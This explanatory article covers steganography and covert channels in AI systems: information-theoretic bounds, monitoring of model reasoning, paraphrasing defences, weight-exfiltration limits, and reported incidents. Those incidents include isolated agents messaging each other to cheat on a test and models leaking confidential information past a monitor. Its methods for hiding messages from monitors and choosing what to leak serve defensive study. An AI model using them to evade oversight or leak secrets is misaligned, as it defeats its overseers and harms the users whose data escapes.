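Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, treats the passive warden's task as a statistical test. Let *P*_C be the probability distribution of innocent texts and *P*_S the distribution of texts that carry hidden messages. Cachin measures the distance between them by their relative entropy:

> *D* = Σ *P*_C(*x*) log₂(*P*_C(*x*) / *P*_S(*x*))

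The sum runs over all possible texts *x*. If *D* is zero, the two distributions are identical and the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin calls this perfect security.

Suppose half of the people who ask about hospital parking on a forum begin their posts with "Hello" and the other half with "Hi". A sender's code makes 56% of their posts begin with "Hello", and nothing else about the posts differs. The distance is about 0.0105 bits per post.

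For any distance, Cachin's bound limits how well the warden can do. If *α* is the chance of accusing an innocent writer and *β* the chance of missing a guilty one, then

> *α* log₂(*α* / (1 − *β*)) + (1 − *α*) log₂((1 − *α*) / *β*) ≤ *D*

For *n* independent texts, *D* becomes *nD*. The table's figures hold if each writer hides messages either in every post or in none, and if the warden is willing to accuse 5% of innocent writers.

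| Posts from each writer | Most that any warden could catch at this distance | Guilty writers caught by counting greetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 61% | 33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A warden who must never accuse an innocent writer does even worse on a single post. The bound becomes *β* ≥ 2^−*D*, so he misses at least 99.3% of posts that contain hidden messages. A small distance therefore protects an agent that hides a message occasionally, but not one that hides something in every message for months.

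Cachin cautioned that the definition's usefulness depends on how accurately innocent text is modelled. If innocent messages are modelled as random strings of bits, an encrypted message is perfectly secure because it is indistinguishable from them, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random strings. The distributions can also depend on circumstances that everyone knows, such as the weather. For example, a post about ice in the hospital car park would be odd in July, though ordinary in January.

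### Undetectable in principle

In 2002, Hopper and colleagues proved that a sender can hide messages from every warden with realistic computing power if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they don't exist, hiding messages this way is impossible.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The sender and receiver already share a secret key.
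- The sender can draw as many ordinary messages as needed from exactly the distribution that the warden considers innocent, including several alternatives from the same point in a conversation.
- Ordinary messages vary enough that no continuation ever has a probability of one half or more.

Hopper and colleagues call the second assumption the weakest point. A person cannot write 20 versions of an email as if each were the first, but a language model comes much closer to meeting the assumption, because software can restart it from the same point any number of times and read its probabilities directly.

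According to *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025), the average number of hidden bits in perfectly secure text cannot exceed the text's entropy. The receiver learns the message only from which text the sender chose, so the message cannot contain more information than that choice. The sender also cannot make the texts more varied than innocent ones without losing perfect security. If there are sixteen equally common ways to ask about parking, the choice among them can carry up to four bits. The limit is lower if people favour one wording, and zero if there is only one natural wording.

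The sender may also have to draw many sample texts to hide a message. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, studied senders who can draw samples but know nothing about the distribution except a lower limit on its variety. To hide *w* bits in each text with near-perfect secrecy and reliability, such a sender must draw on average at least about 2^*w*/5.4 samples per text, which is about three for a four-bit diagnosis and more than 190,000 for 20 bits.

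A sender can avoid this cost by using the probabilities that a language model supplies. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports a method that keeps the distance at zero and uses around 100% of the available entropy.

Capacity drops sharply if the message also has to survive changes to the text. *STEAD* (2026) describes a method designed to withstand alterations such as replaced words. The method could hide 84 bits in 1,000 tokens, compared with 14 for an earlier method. That is about 1% of the text's 7,780 bits of entropy, but at 4 bits per diagnosis it is enough for 21 diagnoses.

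These methods run in the software that picks each token, which a model does not normally control. Evaluations from 2025 and early 2026, including *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* and *NEST*, found that models acting on their own had only a rudimentary ability to hide messages or reasoning in ordinary text. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) found that some newer models could pass confidential information to each other in messages that a monitor had approved, despite being instructed not to.

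### No agreed picture of innocent text

Cachin's test requires the warden to know what innocent text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody knows this for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. To collect a sample of innocent reasoning, a researcher would first have to identify the texts with hidden content, which is what the sample is for. Ordinary reasoning also varies so much between models and training methods that one model's text may be a poor baseline for another's.

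Without a baseline for comparison, inspectors tend to look for text that seems strange or illegible, so they will flag some harmless text and miss hidden messages that look normal. For example, OpenAI's o3 model has produced reasoning with very odd word choices, and researchers can't tell whether these are an attempt at concealment or a harmless by-product of training.

Statistical scores can be weak evidence too. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) scored texts with hidden messages by how unusual they looked to language models, then had a model rewrite them and scored them again. The score fell in 63.3% of cases. A warden who saw both versions and picked the more unusual one would therefore find the original only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and a real warden would see only one version.

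### Comparing readers instead of texts

Anwar and colleagues propose examining what readers can do with a text instead of how it looks. Somebody who hides information usually wants the receiver to use it. If a text helps a reader who can decode it more than an equally capable reader who cannot, it probably contains information that only the first reader can use.

An auditor chooses a task with known correct answers, such as naming the user's diagnosis. Two readers attempt it with and without the text. The Receiver can decode hidden content, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that can't. For each reader, the usable information in the text is the improvement it brings:

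> *I* = best average score with the text − best average score without it

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements, and the normalised gap expresses it as a fraction of the Receiver's:

> gap = *I*_Receiver − *I*_Sentinel
>
> normalised gap = 1 − *I*_Sentinel / *I*_Receiver

Suppose a forum post encodes one of 16 equally likely diagnoses. Reading the post raises the Receiver's accuracy from 6.25% to 100%, an improvement of 93.75 percentage points. If the post also contains an open clue that narrows the diagnosis to four conditions, the Sentinel's accuracy rises from 6.25% to 25%, an improvement of 18.75 points. The gap is 75 points and the normalised gap is 0.8, so the Sentinel misses four fifths of the accuracy that the Receiver gains from the post.

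This measure is related to the older definitions. Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a hidden message, half of the texts do, and the Receiver always knows. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap against the best possible Sentinel is then 1 − *TV*, where *TV* is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between each text's probabilities with and without a hidden message. In the greeting example, *TV* is 0.06, so the best Sentinel judges a single post correctly 53% of the time and the normalised gap is 0.94.

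Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on models that use their own written reasoning, so the same model is both sender and Receiver. In the simplest test, they made a growing share of the reasoning unreadable to the Sentinel while the Receiver saw the original. When the Sentinel and Receiver were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. A weaker Sentinel produced negative gaps when most of the text was still readable, because it depended more on the reasoning than the Receiver did.

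In a second test, models tracked a series of coin flips using private vocabularies. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had none of the Receiver's vocabulary, 0.29 when it had half, and about zero when the Sentinel and Receiver were the same model. When the Sentinel had more time to reason, it worked out the vocabulary more often and the gap shrank.

In a third test, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 read more of the hidden content than Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because the Receiver was also a version of GPT-4.1.

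The result also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, since the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation.

A text can leak information even when the gap is zero. In another test, a model learned to convey loan decisions through the tone of its summaries. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so the Receiver and the Sentinel both predicted the decision with 88% accuracy, and there was no positive gap. Anna's dinner reply would likewise score zero if the Sentinel guessed her pregnancy as easily as the organiser did. The measure detects only information hidden from the Sentinel, so other leaks need a different test.

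The auditor must also be able to run the Receiver under controlled conditions. This is possible when a model reads its own reasoning, but an accomplice who reads a public forum is unlikely to take part in the audit. A Receiver that detects the audit could deliberately perform badly. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly, because a model that ignored its reasoning altogether would stand out, and the Receiver would not have information about how well the Sentinel was doing.

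Any audit of this kind will miss some hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues prove that for every finite list of tasks, some message produces no gap on those tasks but does on another. A message may also be useless until the Receiver learns another fact, which may happen only after the audit. A positive gap is more informative than the absence of one, particularly if it persists with several strong Sentinels, but it does not show that anyone hid the information on purpose.

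### Rewriting by a second model

A warden who cannot detect a hidden message may still be able to destroy it. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden can remove all hidden information by replacing every message with a fresh ordinary one. This also removes whatever the prisoners legitimately wanted to say. Their proof that hidden messages can survive an active warden therefore covers only wardens whose changes are limited, for example to 1% of the bits.

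A common proposal for stopping language models from hiding messages is to have a second model paraphrase each text. If the assistant encodes a diagnosis in its choice among 16 wordings of the parking question, paraphrasing removes the signal. But the assistant could encode the diagnosis in what it asks about, such as the price, the opening hours or the number of disabled spaces. A faithful paraphrase would preserve that signal because what the question asks about is part of its meaning.

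Anwar and colleagues measured this with summaries of loan applications. They trained models to hide one of two facts about the applicant in six ways, two of which used formatting, two wording and two meaning. From the original summaries, a decoder always correctly predicted the loan decision, which depended on the hidden fact. They told a mild rewriter to keep every detail, and a thorough one to keep the content but disrupt anything that might carry a signal.

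| Where the signal was | Decoder's accuracy after mild rewriting | After thorough rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, and predictions based only on the applicant's finances would be right about 70% of the time. The mild rewriter removed only one of the six signals. The thorough rewriter badly damaged all four signals carried by formatting and wording but had almost no effect on the two carried by meaning.

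The thorough rewriter also made the summaries less accurate. A model compared 600 pairs of texts and judged that the thorough rewriter had preserved the content in 84% of them, compared with 97% for the mild rewriter. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

These errors affected decisions. On 2,000 summaries without hidden signals, thorough rewriting reduced a model's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should have been accepted and fell from 67% to 59% on those that should have been rejected, because vague wording had removed some of the reasons to reject them.

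Rewriting a text destroys hidden messages more reliably when the rewriter knows what to remove. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) tested this with messages of about four to six bits, carried by the way a model reasoned instead of by particular words. On a set of difficult science questions, three models still recovered the complete message 89% to 99% of the time after ordinary rewriting. When the rewriter knew which feature of the reasoning to remove, the models recovered it 20% to 41% of the time.

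The targeted defence raised the error rate for single bits from at most 2.4% to between 27% and 37%. If errors were equally likely for zeros and ones, each reasoning step would still carry 0.05 to 0.16 bits, and sending a diagnosis would take roughly 25 to 90 steps with ideal coding. This is a large reduction in capacity, but a warden would rarely know in advance which feature to target, and Zhou and May tested the targeted defence on only one feature.

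Ordinary rewriting did little harm to the reasoning. When models had to work out the final answer from the rewritten steps, their accuracy was within roughly one percentage point of their accuracy with the original steps. Forbidding written reasoning would close the channel, but it lowered accuracy by 20 to 33 points on the science questions and 28 to 43 points on a set of mathematics problems.

Rewriting can also reduce a channel's capacity without closing it. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, rewriting cut one scheme's capacity from about 39 to 14 bits per kilobyte of text, which is still enough to encode three diagnoses in each kilobyte.

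According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has tested for hidden reasoning by training one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on a rewritten version, then comparing their performance. If the second copy does worse, the rewriting may have removed hidden content, or it may have damaged ordinary content. If both do equally well, there may have been nothing hidden, or the hidden content may have survived. The loan experiment suggests that rewriting can both damage ordinary content and leave hidden content intact.

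Rewriting can reveal hidden content as well as remove it. Anwar and colleagues trained a rewriter to reduce the steganographic gap without changing the Receiver's answers. On the coin-flip task, the rewriter nearly eliminated the gap by translating the private vocabulary into terms the Sentinel understood. This would help a warden who reads the rewritten message before deciding whether to forward it, but if the message were forwarded unread, more people could understand the secret.

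## Containing a model that wants to leak

In the experiments on hidden messages, the researchers chose which fact the text would hide, but a model that leaks on purpose can choose for itself after reading everything it has access to. It may ignore the user's diagnosis and use its few bits to reveal whether the user's company is about to be sold. Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem. He argues that capping the number of leaked bits no longer limits the harm once the sender can choose what to leak.

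### From a limit on bits to a limit on harm

The argument starts from Lampson's bill, but in this version the customer can't compute the charge herself, because the pricing program is too complicated to rewrite and its owner won't share it. She can then guarantee only that the total leak stays below the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills.

Schroeder de Witt then replaces the service and its owner with agents that can reason. He says an ordinary program has no reason to leak a customer's credit score rather than a random fragment of the record, but a reasoning agent can recognise that leaking the score would do more harm, and send that.

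The receiver also has to know which question the signal answers. Schroeder de Witt argues that shared knowledge can settle this without using any of the channel's capacity. He relies on a Schelling point, an option that two people choose without communicating because each expects the other to choose it. Two language models trained on similar text may well agree on the most damaging thing anyone could learn from a medical letter. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which may be a single bit.

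A medical letter of 2,000 characters takes up 16,000 bits in a standard encoding. A safeguard that lets one bit escape protects more than 99.99% of the letter's bits, but an employer could learn from that one bit whether the user has cancer.

The last premise is that designers can't close the channel completely. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model should behave, so nobody can certify that it never signals. Several replies to a request may be equally good, and an outsider can't predict which one an honest agent would pick. Capable agents can also hide messages in ways that no realistic monitor would detect.

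Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to single out a damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact.

### How often the conditions hold

An agent that leaks by accident meets the first condition, since it isn't looking for the most damaging fact. A developer who has doubts about a model's goals can't assume that the condition holds. But the contrast with ordinary programs is less sharp than Schroeder de Witt suggests. In Lampson's scenario, the service's owner may have written the program, and could have made it look for the credit score. A language model can also recognise a damaging fact that nobody anticipated when building the system.

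Whether the second condition holds depends on how obvious the damaging fact is. If 16 questions seem equally likely, the sender needs four more bits to indicate which one it is answering, and the two sides also have to agree on which signal means "yes". They have to do this only once if they keep using the same code, and not at all if they arranged it in advance. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same choices without communicating, and preliminary evidence that agents' success at coordinating depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge. He reports no experiment in which two models independently picked the same damaging fact and passed it through a restricted channel, so this step is plausible but untested.

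The third condition is stricter than it sounds, because the answer to a yes-or-no question can have an entropy far below one bit. Suppose an employer wants to know whether someone has a particular illness. If one person in 16 has it, the answer has an entropy of 0.34 bits. If one in 1,000 has it, the entropy is only 0.011 bits, and the channel would have to carry less than that.

Meeting the condition doesn't rule out a harmful leak either. If the receiver misreads a yes-or-no signal 20% of the time, one use of the channel carries at most 0.28 bits, which is below 0.34. But a "yes" still raises the probability that the user has the more common illness from 6% to 21%. Elsewhere in his note, Schroeder de Witt gives a safer test. He says that limiting harm requires the channel to carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

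### Compression and better monitors

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that all this is just data compression, since the sender and receiver share a codebook and the classical theory already allows for any code they might use. He accepts this and says that the classical limits on information still hold. His concern is that the agents choose what the compressed message preserves according to the damage it will do.

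This reply is fair, but it makes the argument less original. Gligor had already argued that the tolerable leak rate depends on the secret, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that later work scores leaks by what an attacker gains from them. In that work, the analyst must specify in advance what the attacker wants. She can repeat the calculation for every damaging fact she thinks of, but the agent may find one she missed.

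Schroeder de Witt also considers the objection that better models help the defender as much as the agents. A more capable monitor can interpret messages more accurately and find more channels. He replies that the agents can counter each improvement. They can obscure their messages so that the monitor can't interpret them, and if a channel's capacity is limited, they can use it to send the most damaging fact. If they authenticate their messages, an auditor can no longer pose as an accomplice to find out whether a channel exists. The skills that help agents build channels, such as planning and programming, are also the ones that developers want for ordinary work.

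Defenders can do more with capable models than the reply implies. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes using the company's strongest models to attack its containment. Engineers can then close or slow the channels those models find before a misaligned model uses them. The reply is more convincing for messages hidden in ordinary text, since a defender can't close that channel without giving up the text.

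### What bandwidth limits protect

Schroeder de Witt concedes that ordinary limits on capacity often work when the harm is spread over many bits. The best example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who obtains a thousandth of the weights cannot run the model, and no single bit summarises the rest.

The table shows how long various secrets would take to leak through channels of different speeds. The two slower speeds are the lowest and highest thresholds in the 1985 guideline.

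| Secret | Size in bits | At 0.1 bits per second | At 100 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 2.5 million years | 2,500 years | 93 days |
| 956 keys of 256 bits | 244,736 | 28 days | 41 minutes | 0.24 seconds |
| One 256-bit key | 256 | 43 minutes | 2.6 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds | A millionth of a second |

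The second row is based on a real case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems in July. The secrets may have varied in length, but a channel that would take 2,500 years to leak the weights could probably leak all 956 secrets in an afternoon.

A thief could reduce the weights to 4 bits per parameter, which would halve the times in the first row, perhaps with some loss of quality. The limit also has to apply to the company's total traffic, because 10,000 machines that each leak 100 bits per second together leak a million bits per second. Some secrets a rival would want are much shorter than the weights. A 3,000-character description of a new training method would take four minutes to leak at 100 bits per second.

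Even so, the first row is a strong argument for limiting bandwidth. A slow theft gives the company time to notice, and a thief who needs several years ends up with an outdated model. The limit works whatever the attacker knows and however cleverly they encode the data, as long as it covers every route out.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, among the measures that protect its model weights from non-state attackers. According to the company's announcement, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the controls use the size of the weights to the defender's advantage. In May 2025, Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.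 This goal concerned weights, not keys or customers' secrets.

After a series of incidents, OpenAI went further and decided in October to keep its most advanced models off the internet during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. These models now practise browsing and searching on offline web pages, according to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This comes close to the total isolation that Lampson considered impractical. It is feasible in training because the model can practise on a copy of a website, but an assistant that books hotels has to contact the real one.

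### Checking replies against the model

A company that sells access to a model can't restrict its outbound traffic to 100 bits per second, because its customers are paying for the replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day, or 93 million bits per second. An attacker who controlled the server could replace the replies with encoded weights and steal a one-terabyte model in about a day. Hiding the weights in natural-looking replies would take longer but be harder to notice.

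Their defence relies on the software using pseudorandom numbers to pick each token from the model's probabilities. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, a trusted copy of the model can repeat the calculation and should nearly always pick the same token. Small rounding differences between computers occasionally change the choice, but in the experiments they made only about 2% of tokens uncertain.

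Undetectable steganography depends on the freedom to choose between tokens, and a known sampling seed removes most of that freedom. Usually only one token is acceptable at each position, and an attacker who writes another risks detection.

The system works in three steps:

1. A gateway logs every request and reply, along with the seed.
2. A separate server picks a random sample of replies and runs each one through a trusted copy of the model. It can process a whole reply at once, which is several times more efficient than generating it.
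3. The server flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to have picked with that seed, and staff investigate.

If *A*ₜ is the set of tokens that the server would accept at position *t*, a reply that passes can leak at most

> Σ log₂ |*A*ₜ| bits

where the sum runs over all positions. Suppose that a 500-token reply has two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else. It can then carry at most 10 bits. If the attacker could choose freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it could carry about 8,600.

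Rinberg and colleagues tested this on replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 real prompts, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they calculated that an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one day. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit, and a real attacker would probably do worse, though one who found prompts with more uncertain tokens could do better than the test prompts suggest.

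The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If this is the rate per token and errors are independent, a 500-token reply would contain at least one false alarm 99% of the time at the higher rate and 5% of the time at the lower one. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores of many tokens into a decision about a user or a machine. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this problem with statistical tests that remain valid however often the defender checks the accumulating evidence.

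The defence does little to protect short secrets. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is about 460,000 bits per second, enough for more than 150 million 256-bit keys a day. Even at 10 bits per reply, a key fits in 26 replies and a diagnosis in one. Random sampling has the same weakness. A terabyte a day is about 500 million typical messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, checking just 0.02% of the traffic would catch about 1,000 of them. But if a thief needed only one message, the chance of the server checking it would be 1 in 5,000.

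A misaligned model poses a more basic problem. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the server, and they say that their method offers no protection if the model itself reveals the weights. The same is true of other secrets. If a model has learned to encode a diagnosis in how it words a question about parking, the trusted copy will choose the same words. The reply will then pass, because the check can establish only that the expected model wrote the text, not that the model was honest.

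Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no side channels, such as timing, and that nobody has tampered with the logs or the checking server. They present the method as one layer among several. Its guarantee covers only text that passes through the gateway, so the company still has to find and close the other routes.

### Two failures of isolation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

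Nobody had asked these agents to communicate, so the incident is evidence of what agents may do without prompting and of what they can do. It also shows that a system can fail to isolate agents even when its designers meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged roughly nine messages a minute over about five days, far more than a channel of a few bits could carry. The incident doesn't test whether strict bandwidth limits work, because the designers had left a much wider route open.

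METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test they were taking. That supports the worry that agents will cross a boundary when it helps them finish a task, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would pass a user's secrets to an outsider. METR's data lacked a small fraction of the communication, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents for help, and these were often unreliable.

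OpenAI's October report describes red-team tests in which agents deliberately attacked the company's containment. According to the report, some agents communicated between isolated tasks through side channels in shared hardware.

These tests show that separating agents in software doesn't fully isolate them while they run on the same machine. 机器之心 reports that most of the channels were slow and hard to use. That would make them nearly useless for stealing weights, but they may still be fast enough to leak a key. Running each agent on its own hardware would remove the shared parts, but would cost much more for a company that runs thousands of agents. A cheaper compromise is to reserve separate machines for the agents that handle the most sensitive data.

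### What a deliberate test cannot show

In most of the October tests, the agents were told which channel to try or given a code to use, according to 机器之心. In another, they received a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. A success in either kind of test proves that the channel exists and that a model can use it with that much help, but it doesn't measure how often the same model would look for such a channel unprompted.

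A failure is harder to interpret, because the agents may have missed a channel that a later model will find, or a model may have performed badly on purpose. Giving the agents more help makes the test more informative about the hardware, since they are less likely to fail for lack of ideas, but even less informative about what they would do on their own.

To learn whether a model is inclined to leak, researchers have to give it an opportunity and a reason to leak without telling it to, and observe what it does. Such tests need many runs. If a model leaks in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 leaks in a million runs. This calculation assumes that the researchers would notice every leak, which is doubtful for well-hidden messages, and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

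A developer can design containment without knowing whether a model is inclined to leak, by assuming that it will use any channel it can. OpenAI's tests are well suited to this purpose. The company notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, which is another reason not to rely on their good behaviour.

### Reducing the damage from a leak

Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that whatever still leaks can't do unacceptable harm. He suggests changing the agents' incentives and controlling what they know in common, but admits that it is unclear how to do the second.

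Replacing keys and passwords regularly is ordinary security practice, and it makes leaked copies worthless. If a company replaces a 256-bit key every 30 minutes, at most 180 bits can leak at 0.1 bits per second before the key expires, and a thief would still have to search about 2⁷⁶ possibilities in that time. At 100 bits per second, the company would have to replace the key every couple of seconds, so this protection works only with a strict limit on bandwidth.

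A leaked diagnosis can't be replaced the way a leaked password can. The sale of a company is secret only until it is announced, but a single bit leaked the day before could earn a trader a large profit. For secrets like these, it is safer to withhold the information from agents that don't need it, and to prevent agents that do need it from contacting outsiders while they work.
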